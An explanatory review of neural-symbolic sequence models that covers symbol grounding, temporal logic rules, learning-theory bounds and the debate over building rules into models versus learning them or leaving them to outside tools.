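# Neural-Symbolic Sequence Models: The Evidence on Data Efficiency and Interpretability

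## What neural-symbolic sequence models are

A neural-symbolic sequence model is a machine-learning system that processes an ordered series of inputs, such as video frames, words or sensor readings, in two stages. First, a neural network turns each raw input into symbols, which are named statements that can be true or false ("the road is blocked"). The system then applies explicit rules, written in logic or as a small program, to those symbols across the sequence to produce the answer. The usual alternative is an end-to-end network, a neural network that learns to go from raw input to final answer without explicit rules. Advocates of the neural-symbolic design (often spelled "neurosymbolic") expect that people will be able to inspect it and that it will need less training data, since the network does not have to learn what the rules already contain.

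De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, note that the field has no generally accepted formal definition, and that the computer scientist Henry Kautz distinguished six kinds of neural-symbolic integration, some much looser than others. In their own definition, a logic determines which combinations of symbols satisfy a formula, and a belief function, usually a neural network, gives each combination a weight. Inference means adding up the weights of the combinations that satisfy the formula. Most of the temporal systems fit this definition, but a language model that passes a problem to a separate logic program fits only a looser one.

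### A running example

*NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) explains its system with a driving rule: if the driver is tired or the road is blocked, the car must not be going fast at the next step. The input is a series of images, and three symbols describe each image: tired, blocked and fast. For an image of a tired driver moving slowly on a clear road, the correct reading is "tired, not blocked, not fast". The training data don't include such readings. Each series has only one label, which records whether the series obeys the rule.

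(The experiments on this task use synthetic pictures, in which one emoji stands for the true value of a symbol and another for the false value, with random noise on top. Each training set has 100 series that satisfy the pattern and 100 that do not. Nobody should picture dashcam footage.)

The model has two parts, a perception network and a rule component. The perception network takes one image at a time and returns a probability for each symbol, say 0.8 for tired, 0.3 for blocked and 0.6 for fast. The rule component takes these probabilities for the whole series and returns the probability that the series obeys the rule. A person writes the rule beforehand, and training changes only the perception network.

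The rule doesn't specify what a blocked road looks like. Learning which raw inputs a symbol refers to is the problem of symbol grounding. The temporal systems mostly rely on distant supervision, which means training with labels only on the final answer and none on the intermediate symbols. This avoids paying people to label every image. *LTLZinc* (Lorello, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this approach. A network *g* maps each input *x* to a symbol, a fixed function *φ* with no trainable parameters maps the symbols to a final label *z*, and training adjusts *g* until *φ*(*g*(*x*₁), …, *g*(*xₙ*)) equals *z* as often as possible.

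A network can learn to recognise individual images from a single yes-or-no label on each series. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) gives a factory example with the rule "do not package until inspection has been completed". Suppose a series of images is labelled as breaking this rule, but the network misreads some of them, so that the series appears to comply. The model's answer then contradicts the label, the training loss is large, and the correction passes back through the rule to the network's readings of the individual images. Over many series, the network settles on readings that fit the labels.

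A network can fit the labels and still be wrong about the images, so researchers measure two things. Sequence accuracy is the share of whole series that get the correct final label, and grounding accuracy is the share of individual inputs that get the correct symbol. The driver rule shows how much the two measures can differ. "Tired" and "blocked" appear in the rule only in the phrase "tired or blocked", so a network that swaps them still classifies every series correctly. However, it assigns the wrong symbols to every image where exactly one of them is true, and more labels of the same kind will not correct the error.

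Umili, Capobianco and De Giacomo encountered this in *Grounding LTLf Specifications in Image Sequences*, using a game modelled on Minecraft in which an agent must collect a gem and a pickaxe in either order, then reach a door without touching lava. Their model could confuse the gem with the pickaxe and still reach top sequence accuracy. This is a reasoning shortcut, the field's term for a wrong assignment of meanings that still gives correct final answers.

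### Automata and temporal logic

Most of these systems store a temporal rule as an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence step by step and accepts or rejects it. The driver rule needs three states, here called "clear", "warned" and "violated". The machine starts in "clear" and moves to "warned" when an image shows a tired driver or a blocked road. If the next image shows the car going fast, the machine moves to "violated" and stays there. Otherwise, it stays in "warned" if that image also shows a tired driver or a blocked road, and returns to "clear" if it doesn't. The machine accepts any sequence that does not end in "violated".

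Strictly, this is a symbolic automaton, because its moves between states are governed by logical formulas over several symbols, such as "tired or blocked". A classical automaton would need a separate arrow for every combination of truth values, of which there are eight for three symbols and 32 for five. A related device, the Moore machine, attaches an output to each state instead of just marking it accept or reject.

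People rarely want to draw automata by hand, and a common way to write the rule is LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces. A trace is the series of truth values, one set for each step. LTLf adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- "Next A" holds if there is a following step and A is true in it.
- "Eventually A" holds if A is true now or at some later step.
- "Always A" holds if A is true now and at every later step.
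- "A until B" holds if B is true now or at some later step, and A is true at every step before that.

The driver rule then becomes "always, if tired or blocked, then next not fast". If the last image shows a tired driver, there is no next step, so "next not fast" is false and the sequence breaks the rule even though no one has driven fast. The logic therefore has a second operator, "weak next", which is also true when there is no next step. The automaton described above accepts such a sequence, so it matches the weak version.

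Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) note in *DeepDFA* that every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton, though it can be enormous in the worst case. Some automata have no equivalent LTLf formula, such as one that checks whether an event occurs an even number of times. The rules in published experiments are mostly short. Many come from Declare, a set of patterns that business process analysts use, such as "if A occurs, B must eventually follow" or "B cannot occur before A has occurred".

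The perception network returns degrees of confidence, but classical logic uses only true and false, so the model also needs a way to apply logic to intermediate values. Probabilistic systems use weighted model counting, which adds up the probabilities of all the truth assignments that satisfy a formula. Others use fuzzy semantics, which calculates truth values between 0 and 1 by fixed arithmetic instead of computing exact probabilities. These methods can give different results. If "tired" and "blocked" each get 0.5 and are independent, the probability of "tired or blocked" is 0.75. Gödel fuzzy logic takes the larger of the two values and gives 0.5, while Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic adds them, up to a maximum of 1, and gives 1, or fully true.

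### Three ways to couple the network to the rules

In the design described so far, the rules are a layer of the model, and every prediction passes through them, both during and after training. *NeSyA* and *DeepDFA* build this layer from an automaton, whereas *T-ILR* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the LTLf formula directly. Because the layer remains after training, a user can read the rule and look up which symbol values went into it. With an automaton, the user can also see which state it had probably reached at each step. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that such an explanation is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not show how the network arrived at its symbols.

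A rule can also enter as a training penalty. The standard example is the semantic loss of Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*. The developer trains on

existing loss + *w* · semantic loss,

where *w* is a weight that the developer chooses. To see what the second term measures, imagine drawing each output as true or false at random, with the probabilities that the network has assigned. The semantic loss is proportional to the negative logarithm of the chance that the draw satisfies the rule. It is zero when the network is certain of a combination that the rule allows, and it grows as the network puts more of its confidence on forbidden ones.

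The penalty applies only during training. Afterward, the developer can still read the rule in the training code and test outputs against it, but the finished network has no component that can be inspected to see the rule being applied. Andreoni and colleagues consider this a key limitation of loss-based methods. A penalty also does not guarantee that outputs on future inputs will satisfy the rule, because training can allow violations that reduce other parts of the loss.

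Rules can be built into a model, through a layer or a penalty in its training loss, or left to an outside tool. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes Logic-LM, which uses an outside tool. A language model translates a problem from prose into formal logic, a deterministic solver does the inference, and the solver's error messages go back to the language model so that it can repair the translation. For the driving task, a pretrained model (a large language or vision-language model already trained on broad data) could list the symbols in each frame, and a few lines of ordinary code could check the rule. Anyone can inspect both the rule and the solver's steps at the time of use. The weak point is the translation, because a solver given the wrong symbols can reach a wrong verdict even when its inference is correct.

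### What "data-efficient" and "interpretable" can mean

A model is more data-efficient if it needs fewer training examples or labels to reach a given accuracy. Marra and colleagues call the idea that explicit rules improve data efficiency a research hypothesis, and that description seems right. The idea covers several hypotheses, since "data" can refer to different things.

Data efficiency can mean needing fewer training sequences. Experimenters test this by shrinking the training set and comparing how fast the accuracy of different models falls. In their work on image sequences, Umili and colleagues cut the share of possible symbol sequences in the training set from 50% to 40% and the share of available digit images from 85% to 15%.

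Another is the number of labels per sequence. A series of 30 images with three symbols would need 90 labels if people annotated every symbol in every image, but only one under distant supervision. Manginas and colleagues note that labels for whole sequences are also easier to obtain. Distant supervision therefore reduces labelling work compared with annotating images by hand, but not compared with training an end-to-end network, which can use the same single label per series.

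Comparisons of this kind depend heavily on the baseline. When Xu and colleagues classified handwritten digits with only 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, the rule "exactly one class is true" raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. But a generic penalty on uncertain predictions, with no logical rule, reached 96.3% from the same data. Most of the gain therefore came from using the unlabelled images rather than from the rule.

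The third quantity is interaction with an environment. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, and it has to do so in few trials. Temporal rules are useful where the reward depends on what happened earlier, as with the gem, the pickaxe and the door. A Moore machine that outputs the rewards in such a task is called a reward machine. *DeepDFA* and *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) both cover this setting. The latter assumes that exactly one symbol holds at each step, which makes grounding an ordinary classification problem. A result about the number of labels needed does not carry over to the number of trials. In the Minecraft-style data of Umili and colleagues, for example, labels are plentiful because the reward supplies one at every step.

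"Interpretable" is an equally loose term. It can mean that a person can read the rule, that a person can trace a verdict of "violated" back to the image and symbols that caused it, or that a person can correct a symbol, changing "blocked" to "not blocked" for one image and getting a new verdict. Correction requires a concept bottleneck, a layer of human-named variables through which every prediction must pass. In principle, a model with a rule layer offers all three, while a model trained with a penalty may offer only a readable rule that its predictions need not follow. Tracing and correcting also require good grounding. With the swapped network from the driving example, a clear trace would show a blocked road as the cause when the driver was tired.

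### Origins

The idea of putting rules into neural networks is older than deep learning. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues, 2019) traces it to KBANN and CILP, two systems from the 1990s that encoded logical rules in a network's weights, refined them by training and let researchers extract rules from the trained network. In the early 2000s researchers extended CILP to temporal logic with ensembles of recurrent networks. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni and colleagues) notes that these temporal systems took the truth values of their symbols as given, so they had no grounding problem to solve.

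Around 2018, semantic loss and DeepProbLog, a probabilistic logic language that includes neural networks, combined logic with raw images, but for problems without a time dimension. In 2023, Umili, Capobianco and De Giacomo used a fuzzy automaton to apply distant supervision to temporal rules, to their knowledge for the first time. *NeSyA* replaced the fuzzy arithmetic with exact probabilities in 2024. In the same year, *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models* combined neural-symbolic methods with Markov models, which break a sequence into step-by-step probabilities. In 2025, *T-ILR* removed the automaton, and *LTLZinc* provided a generator of benchmark tasks. In 2026, *DeepDFA* extended the automaton approach to reinforcement learning, and *Time to Reason* compared the fuzzy semantics with each other and with *NeSyA*'s probabilities.

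## The case for building rules into the model

Advocates of built-in rules mostly start from the weaknesses of end-to-end networks. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) repeat the common complaints that deep learning is easy to fool, gives answers nobody can explain, and needs too much data and computing power. They call the remedy a third wave of AI. In *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025) describe the first two waves as the knowledge-based systems of the 1980s, which were well-founded but inefficient, and the deep learning of the 2010s, which is efficient but unsound.

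Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, makes a more practical case with Belle in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026). They note that many applications have no large dataset, and that experts often know things the available data do not reflect. The most cautious claim comes from Luc De Raedt's circle at the Belgian university KU Leuven, where part of the work on *NeSyA* took place. Manginas and colleagues write only that combining networks with symbolic reasoning will "possibly" help with data efficiency, generalization and explainability.

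d'Avila Garcez and Lamb have in mind a cycle in which people put rules into a network, train it, extract new rules from it and revise them. The Leuven system instead keeps its rule fixed, and the arguments below apply most directly to that approach.

### Leaving the rule out of the learning problem

An end-to-end network that judges driving series has to learn from the labels both what a tired driver or a blocked road looks like and which orders of events break the rule. If the rule is already written down, the network only has to learn the first. Marra and colleagues, who wrote up discussions at an October 2026 workshop of the French research organisation CNRS, describe this in terms of the hypothesis space, the set of functions that training chooses from. Rules shrink that set, so a smaller model and less data might be enough.

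*Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) compares two systems on Sudoku. In NeurASP, a network reads the digits in a picture of the puzzle and a logic solver fills in the grid. After training on 25 examples, all of its grids obeyed the rules. A recurrent relational network, which has to learn the rules from data, needed 216,000 examples to reach comparable accuracy on familiar puzzles.

The two systems are not learning the same thing. Kong and colleagues accept this objection and call the mismatch the "mechanism of action", since they recommend turning a reasoning task into a perception task. That is a good reply if the question is whether to write down a rule one already has, but it doesn't justify relying on NeurASP's perfect score. The score measures whether its grids obey the rules of Sudoku, and the solver ensures that however badly the network reads the digits. If the network reads a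 3 as an 8, the solver either finds no solution or correctly solves the wrong puzzle.

### How much a known rule could save

A standard result in learning theory makes the argument exact. Suppose a learner has a finite set *H* of candidate functions, the right one is among them, and the learner picks any candidate that agrees with all *m* training examples. A candidate that is wrong on more than a fraction *e* of cases agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − *e*, and with all *m* of them with probability below (1 − *e*)^*m*, which is at most exp(−*em*). There are at most |*H*| such bad candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |*H*| · exp(−*em*). To keep that chance below *d*, it is enough to have

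*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/*d*)) / *e*.

Suppose the inputs are series of three images, and the images come in ten kinds, the handwritten digits 0 to 9. A series is labelled "yes" if the digits never go down, as in 2, 2, 7. There are 1,000 possible series of kinds, so a learner with no built-in knowledge has to consider 2^1000 ways of labelling them. A learner with the rule built in only has to match the ten kinds of image to the ten digit names, which can be done in 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways. The table sets *e* and *d* to 0.05 and adds two cases in between, in which the only built-in knowledge is that the rule is some automaton of a given size.

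| What the learner knows | ln\|*H*\|, series of three | Sufficient examples, series of three | Sufficient examples, series of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 693 | 13,900 | 138,700 |
| The rule is an automaton with eleven states | 271 | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| The rule is an automaton with three states | 35 | 760 | 760 |
| The exact rule | 15.1 | 360 | 360 |

The top and bottom rows support the advocates' case, since knowing the rule cuts the sufficient number of examples by a factor of almost 40, and by almost 400 if the series is one image longer. The middle rows show that the benefit of knowing the exact rule depends on how simple the rule is. An automaton for "never goes down" needs eleven states, one for each possible last digit and one for failure, so knowing the exact rule still greatly reduces the number of examples. But the driver rule needs only three states. For a rule that simple,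 most of the reduction comes from knowing that the rule is simple, and a learner could assume that without anyone writing the rule down.

None of these numbers predicts what a real network needs. A network's architecture and training method heavily favour some functions over others, so it doesn't search through all possible functions. The top row is therefore a much weaker baseline than an actual end-to-end network.

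The bound is also sufficient but not necessary. If all 1,000 series are equally likely, about 3,000 random examples will include 95% of them on average, so a learner could rely on memorization alone with less than a quarter of the 13,900 examples.

The calculation also assumes that the learner can already sort images into ten kinds. A real network has to learn this from pixels, and the rule helps only indirectly. Finally, *e* is the error on the labels of whole series, so a low value does not rule out reasoning shortcuts.

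### When sequence labels are enough to learn the symbols

Bounding the error on the symbols themselves takes a different theory. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, supplied the first one for distant supervision. They assume that the learner knows the rule, that the inputs in a series are independent draws from one distribution, and that some available classifier fits the labels perfectly. (Video breaks the second assumption, because each frame resembles the one before.)

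Their condition is that when every input in a series is of the same kind, changing them all to another kind must change the final label. Adding digits meets this condition, since three 4s and three 5s have different sums. XOR, which is true when two binary digits differ, does not, because two 0s and two 1s give the same answer. A classifier that swaps 0 and 1 gets every digit wrong but still produces the correct XOR label every time.

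The condition looks odd, but Wang and colleagues want a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution of inputs. One such distribution produces the same image over and over. If misreading that image leaves the final label unchanged, no amount of training will reveal the mistake. The condition is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee.

This condition is very hard to meet on the tasks in this field. A yes-or-no label has two values, so it can separate at most two kinds of input. The driver rule fails because it has eight kinds of image, one for each combination of tired, blocked and fast. The rule "never goes down" also fails, because a series of identical digits always gets a "yes".

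Even where the condition holds, the guarantee requires a lot of data. For *c* kinds of input, series of length *M* and a tolerated symbol error of *ε*, the sufficient number of series grows roughly as *c*^(2*M*−2)/*ε*^*M*, multiplied by terms for the complexity of the network. With ten digits and 5% error, that factor is 40,000 for pairs and 80 million for triples. The counting bound above gave only 360 because it limits the error in labels rather than symbols. These errors can differ greatly. If one kind of image makes up a tenth of the inputs, and misreading it changes the label only when all three images are of that kind, a network that always misreads it gets 10% of symbols wrong but only 0.1% of labels, so the labels carry little information about the mistake.

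Wang and colleagues prove a much better rate, proportional to 1/*ε*, for rules with at least one position where changing the input always changes the label. Sums have this property, but products don't, because once one digit is zero the others no longer matter. Most temporal rules are like products. For example, once a car has broken an "always" rule, later images can't change the label.

*A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2025) sets weaker requirements than earlier work. It treats training as a constraint problem, in which a solution is a way of reading the inputs that fits all the labels. If there is exactly one solution, the task is learnable, and the paper gives a number of examples sufficient to keep the symbol error below a chosen level. If there are two or more, extra data cannot distinguish between them. The rule "never goes down" should pass this test, provided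 that every series can appear in training and the network gives all images of the same digit the same name. The labels of mixed series such as 7, 2, 2 then reveal the order of the digits, and only one naming fits that order.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) similarly examines whether the rules themselves admit exactly one mapping from inputs to symbols, and whether that mapping is the intended one. This seems the most useful form of the theory for practitioners, because it directs their attention to the rules before they spend money on training.

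Wang and colleagues also cover learners that know only a family of possible rules. The number of examples sufficient for learning then rises with the family's complexity, much as in the middle rows of the table. The learner must also recognise every kind of input at least some of the time.

The experiments used weighted sums of handwritten digits. When the weights were not given, DeepProbLog reached a digit accuracy of 96% from 4,000 sums of two digits, the same as ordinary supervised training on 8,000 labelled samples. With three digits per sum, the accuracy of another system, NeuroLog, fell from 97% to 61%, but pretraining on just 16 labelled digits brought it back to 97%. When the weights were given, accuracy stayed above 98% even with ten digits per sum. So building in the rule helped most on longer sums, and a few labelled digits could make up for much of its absence.

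### Rules that hold for longer sequences

Because the driver rule uses the word "always", it applies equally to a series of three images or 300. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb give a general reason why networks struggle to learn such statements. To learn from examples that something holds in every case, a learner would in principle have to see every case, so in practice it has to generalize from incomplete evidence. Reasoning from the statement is then easy. A single example can establish that some case exists, but reasoning from that claim takes more work. Their illustration is a network that learns from graphs of certain sizes whether a graph contains a route through every point and back to the start. The written definition of such a route applies to graphs of any size.

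*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) gives a smaller example, in which a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network, is trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, the network typically outputs 1110, because the last digit was 0 in every training example. A person sees at once that the task is to copy the number.

The perceptron in this example has separate weights for each position, so what it learns about the first digit doesn't carry over to the last. A recurrent network can avoid this problem because it reads a sequence one step at a time with the same weights. The example is therefore a weaker argument against networks in general, but it still supports building in the structure of the task.

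Kong and colleagues report a similar failure on Sudoku. SATNet, a network that learns the constraints from solved puzzles, solves 98.3% of puzzles with 31 to 42 digits filled in, as in its training data, but only 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34. A later network, AKOrN, solves 89.5% of the harder puzzles with a great deal of extra computation, so the failure was partly due to SATNet's design. By contrast, Marra and colleagues cite neural-symbolic systems that generalized from short to long numbers in addition and from fewer to more disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

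The rule applies equally well to longer series, but the network's errors in reading images accumulate. If the network reads 99% of images correctly and a single misreading changes the verdict, the model will classify about 90% of ten-image series correctly but only 37% of hundred-image series. Marra and colleagues add that the benefit depends on whether the rule is still valid in the new setting.

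### Tracing a prediction through named symbols

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb concede that a large set of rules may be no easier to understand as a whole than a large network. Their claim is about single cases. A rule-based system can show the steps that led to a particular answer, whereas a record of a network's activations shows only how numbers moved through it. For a driving series the steps might be "road blocked in image 12, car fast in image 13, rule broken". Someone who disagrees can then say which part is wrong, and may even accept the verdict while rejecting the reason for it.

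The alternative is to explain a finished network from outside, for example by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb object that many such explanations have low fidelity, meaning they do not match what the network does. They single out LIME, a popular tool for explaining individual predictions. A built-in rule avoids this problem, but only for its own part of the computation.

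Marra and colleagues add that when a user corrects a wrong symbol in the trace, the developer can use the correction to train the network not to repeat the mistake. They acknowledge that people who already have good reason to trust a model may not need explanations.

### Checking and editing the rule

People can inspect a written rule before they use the model. A traffic lawyer could read the driver rule and object that one step is too little time to brake, and a programmer could then change "next" to "within two steps" without changing the network. In an end-to-end network, the old rule is spread across the weights, so the developer would have to relabel the series and train again. Wang and colleagues count being able to reuse learned classifiers as an advantage of keeping the two parts separate. The edit works only if the symbols mean what their names suggest, because a network that has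 learned just enough to satisfy the old rule may fail under the new one.

Developers can also use a rule to check outputs. Kong and colleagues argue that even when a model is 99.9% accurate, a user can't tell from that figure whether a particular answer is correct. They propose that a symbolic checker examine every answer and that a solver take over whenever the check fails. With AKOrN on the harder puzzles, the network's answer would pass the check 89.5% of the time and the solver would handle the rest. They recommend this approach where people can state the constraints exactly, checking an answer takes much less computation than finding one, and violations have serious consequences.

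Sudoku and many scheduling problems meet all three conditions. A Sudoku checker needs only the grid and the given digits, but checking the verdict "rule broken" on a video requires knowing whether the road really was blocked, which is what the network had to infer. For most of the sequence tasks in this field, then, a certificate covers the step from symbols to verdict but not the step from images to symbols. The argument is stronger when the model has to act. Marra and colleagues describe shielding, in which a separate layer blocks any action that would violate a formal specification, both in training and in use. A shield could stop the car from speeding up after a blocked road, but its guarantee also depends on assumptions about what the car perceives.

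## The case for learning from data or leaving rules to outside tools

People who doubt the value of built-in rules disagree on the alternative. Some think a network should learn the structure of a task from data, including any rules. Others would write the rules but keep them in ordinary software, such as a solver, a program interpreter or a proof checker, and have a pretrained model call that software when needed.

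### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for learning is *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes a pattern that recurred in several fields over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a domain into a program, which "always helps in the short term". Progress then stalls, and a rival approach wins by applying much more computation to search or learning. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that used knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract.

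Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. When computing power is fixed, adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But far more computing power becomes available in little more than the length of a typical research project, and hand-written knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make the extra power harder to use. He therefore wants researchers to build in only general methods for discovering structure.

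Sutton's examples don't all apply to written rules. In chess, the human knowledge that proved less effective was advice about how to play well. The rules of chess stayed in the program, and nobody thinks it should have had to learn them from old games. In the published experiments, the driver rule is like the rules of chess because it defines the correct label. On a real road, where the label might record whether an expert judged the drive unsafe, the same rule would be closer to advice, and his warning would apply.

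Sutton has since extended the argument to language models. In a 2025 essay, summarized in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, he and David Silver call for systems that improve by acting in the world instead of building on human data. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he describes language models as both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they showed how far computation can scale but depend on a finite stock of human writing. He also says that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle, but complains that people attached to existing knowledge have tended to neglect learning.

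Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, suggests that language models may even be evidence against the lesson, since they work because of the scale of human data and not just computation. In her slides, she distinguishes a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost. The soft reading is more difficult for advocates of built-in rules to dismiss. However, it doesn't specify how long the "short term" in which such rules help will last on a particular task, and a factory's inspection system may be scrapped before it ends.

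### Spreading the cost of data

The obvious objection to learning everything is the amount of data it takes, but the developer needs that data only once, for pretraining. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, put the training text of language models at trillions of words, compared with an estimated 10 million to 100 million for a person. Once trained, a model can learn many new tasks from a few examples each, so a user who needs only ten labelled examples has little reason to care how many words went into pretraining.

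Griffiths and colleagues argue that pretraining gives networks the kind of rule-like, fast learning that researchers used to think required explicit symbols. Meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones, can have the same effect. They add that the training data mostly come from symbolic systems, such as grammar and programming languages. The process therefore still involves rules, which people followed when they produced the data.

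Even without pretraining, networks now need far less data than the older comparisons suggest. The recurrent relational network that Kong and colleagues compared with NeurASP took 216,000 Sudoku examples. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained a network with only 5 million parameters on 1,000 puzzles. The network has no built-in Sudoku rules and repeatedly revises a proposed answer and a set of working notes. It solved 87.4% of about 423,000 difficult test puzzles, compared with 55% for an earlier model of the same type. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) lists a later network at 98.75%.

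Repeated revision seems to account for much of this. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), two transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly solved 51.4% and 48.4% of 500 test puzzles, while a plain transformer solved almost none. Repetition is the sort of general method that Sutton would build in, since it uses no knowledge of Sudoku.

But the figure of 1,000 puzzles understates the help that people gave. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025) reports that the developers of the 55% model added 1,000 variants of each puzzle, for a training set of 1,001,000 grids. *Accelerating Training Speed of Tiny Recursive Models with Curriculum Guided Adaptive Recursion* (2025) describes variants of this kind: rotations, reflections and rearranged blocks. Someone has to know that these changes turn one valid puzzle into another, so people supply part of the rule through the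 data.

It is also doubtful that the networks learned the rules. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the 55% and 87.4% models solved none of the 4×4 puzzles they were given. The paper's own network treats the digits as interchangeable labels, which is built-in knowledge, though much weaker than the full rules. It scored 98.8% on ordinary 9×9 puzzles after 128 rounds of revision, against 79.8% for Jolicoeur-Martineau's design.

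Advocates of built-in rules can accept all of this but reply that most specialised domains have neither 1,000 solved examples nor a known way to generate more from them. A factory that wants to enforce "do not package until inspection has been completed" already has the rule in its manual and can write it in one line of logic. Pretraining may not help much with images of an unusual machine. Marra and colleagues therefore recommend the approach for applications that do not need a full foundation model, their term for a large pretrained model, and they consider the money and energy required as well as the data.

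### Incomplete rules and later interpretation

The factory is a favourable case because its rule is short and complete. The driver rule leaves out ice, a child at the kerb, and cases where sudden braking would cause a crash. Sutton expects any such list to go on forever, because the world is far more complex than any description of it. Kong and colleagues grant that in logistics or legal compliance people often know only some of the constraints, and that some constraints are preferences that can be broken at a penalty. They propose enforcing the constraints that people can state. In drug discovery, for example, a program could enforce the known rules of chemical bonding while a network estimates toxicity.

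That works if the known part is correct and can be separated from the rest. It is less convincing for the driver rule, where an exception can reverse the verdict.

People may also be able to interpret a network after training, which would give them less reason to design it around named symbols. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos et al., 2026) approximates the internal vectors of language models with an equation that pairs each word with a role, such as subject or object. When the researchers edited a vector to move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in a sentence, the model behaved as if it had read the altered sentence. Such edits worked about 90% of the time in the model they studied most closely. However, the researchers had to guess beforehand which roles to look for, and they chose tasks that a simple program could do perfectly. Auditing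 a network's verdict on a noisy video would be much harder.

### What a comparison with a built-in rule measures

If only one of two models has the rule, a large gap in accuracy shows that the rule is useful, but not that the neural-symbolic method learns better. In an extreme example from *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), models learn to read handwritten digits from labels on their sums. A model with the rules of addition read 95.4% of the digits correctly, while four networks without them managed between 8.6% and 13.2%. The paper concludes that learning from such weak labels requires outside knowledge. But nothing in the four networks' training ties a particular output to a particular digit, so their expected score is about 10%, the same as guessing.

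*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) makes a better comparison, because it supplies the same rule in two ways. One model has addition built in as a layer, another uses it only as a training penalty, and a third has no rule. The table gives the median share of sums each model got right when adding two handwritten numbers.

| Digits in each number | Rule as a layer | Rule as a penalty | No rule |
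|---|---|---|---|
| One | 97.9% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Two | 95.6% | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| Three | 94.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

So access to the rule during training was not enough, and on the easiest task it made no real difference. The developers did not tune the weight of the penalty, and they present the experiments mainly as a demonstration of their software. But as with the two Sudoku systems, the models are learning different things, because only the first has a layer that does the addition. The fairest comparison would therefore be with a network that can read digits and use a calculator.

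### Leaving the rules to outside tools

Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, essentially argue for leaving rules to outside tools. In their approach, a pretrained model reads the symbols from the input and an ordinary program reasons over them, without any training for the task.

If the perception model is already trained, the rules do not need differentiable logic, meaning logic written so that small changes in its inputs produce smooth changes in its output. A rule layer needs it to pass training corrections back to the perception network, and a network that is already trained receives no corrections. The rule program can then use plain true and false, look things up in a database or call an industrial solver, and its author does not have to choose a fuzzy semantics. Marra and colleagues point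 out that training can also work without differentiable logic. In abductive learning, a solver revises the network's predicted symbols until they fit the rule and the known answer, and the network then trains on the revised symbols as if they were ordinary labels.

Stein and colleagues also argue against task-specific training. One reason is that pretrained models keep improving, so effort spent on a small perception network loses its value. The pretrained models in their experiments, such as GPT-4o, are already well behind current ones. Another reason is that a network trained on a small dataset also learns its quirks. When the researchers added 3% random noise to images of handwritten formulas, accuracy fell by 21 percentage points for the trained system and by 6 for the prompted one.

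The third reason is that training through a program makes reasoning shortcuts and similar misreadings more likely. On a plant-identification task, Stein and colleagues asked people to rate the trained system's descriptions of leaf shape for leaves that it had classified correctly and the prompted system had not. The raters judged 60% of the descriptions to be wrong. Some of the trained system's advantage in accuracy therefore came from incorrect descriptions that still led to the right classification.

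Advocates of built-in rules reply that an outside tool cannot correct a perception error. Suppose a car is certainly fast in all four images of a series and the driver is certainly alert. The perception model gives a 0.4 probability that the road is blocked in each of the first three images. If it passes on only its best guess for each image, the tool receives "not blocked" three times and classifies the series as obeying the rule. A probabilistic rule layer calculates a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) that the road was blocked at least once, and classifies the series as probably breaking the rule. This calculation assumes that the three readings are independent, which is rarely true of neighbouring video frames. A pretrained model could also pass its probabilities to a program that does the same calculation.

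The reply is stronger on learning. If the pretrained model always overlooks a certain kind of road barrier, labelled series will reveal the wrong verdicts, but the prompted system will keep making them. A model with a rule layer can use those labels to improve its perception. Stein and colleagues accept that the pretrained model may need further training in specialised domains that lack pretraining data. If only whole series are labelled, that training again needs a way to carry corrections back through the program to the model, such as a rule layer or abductive learning.

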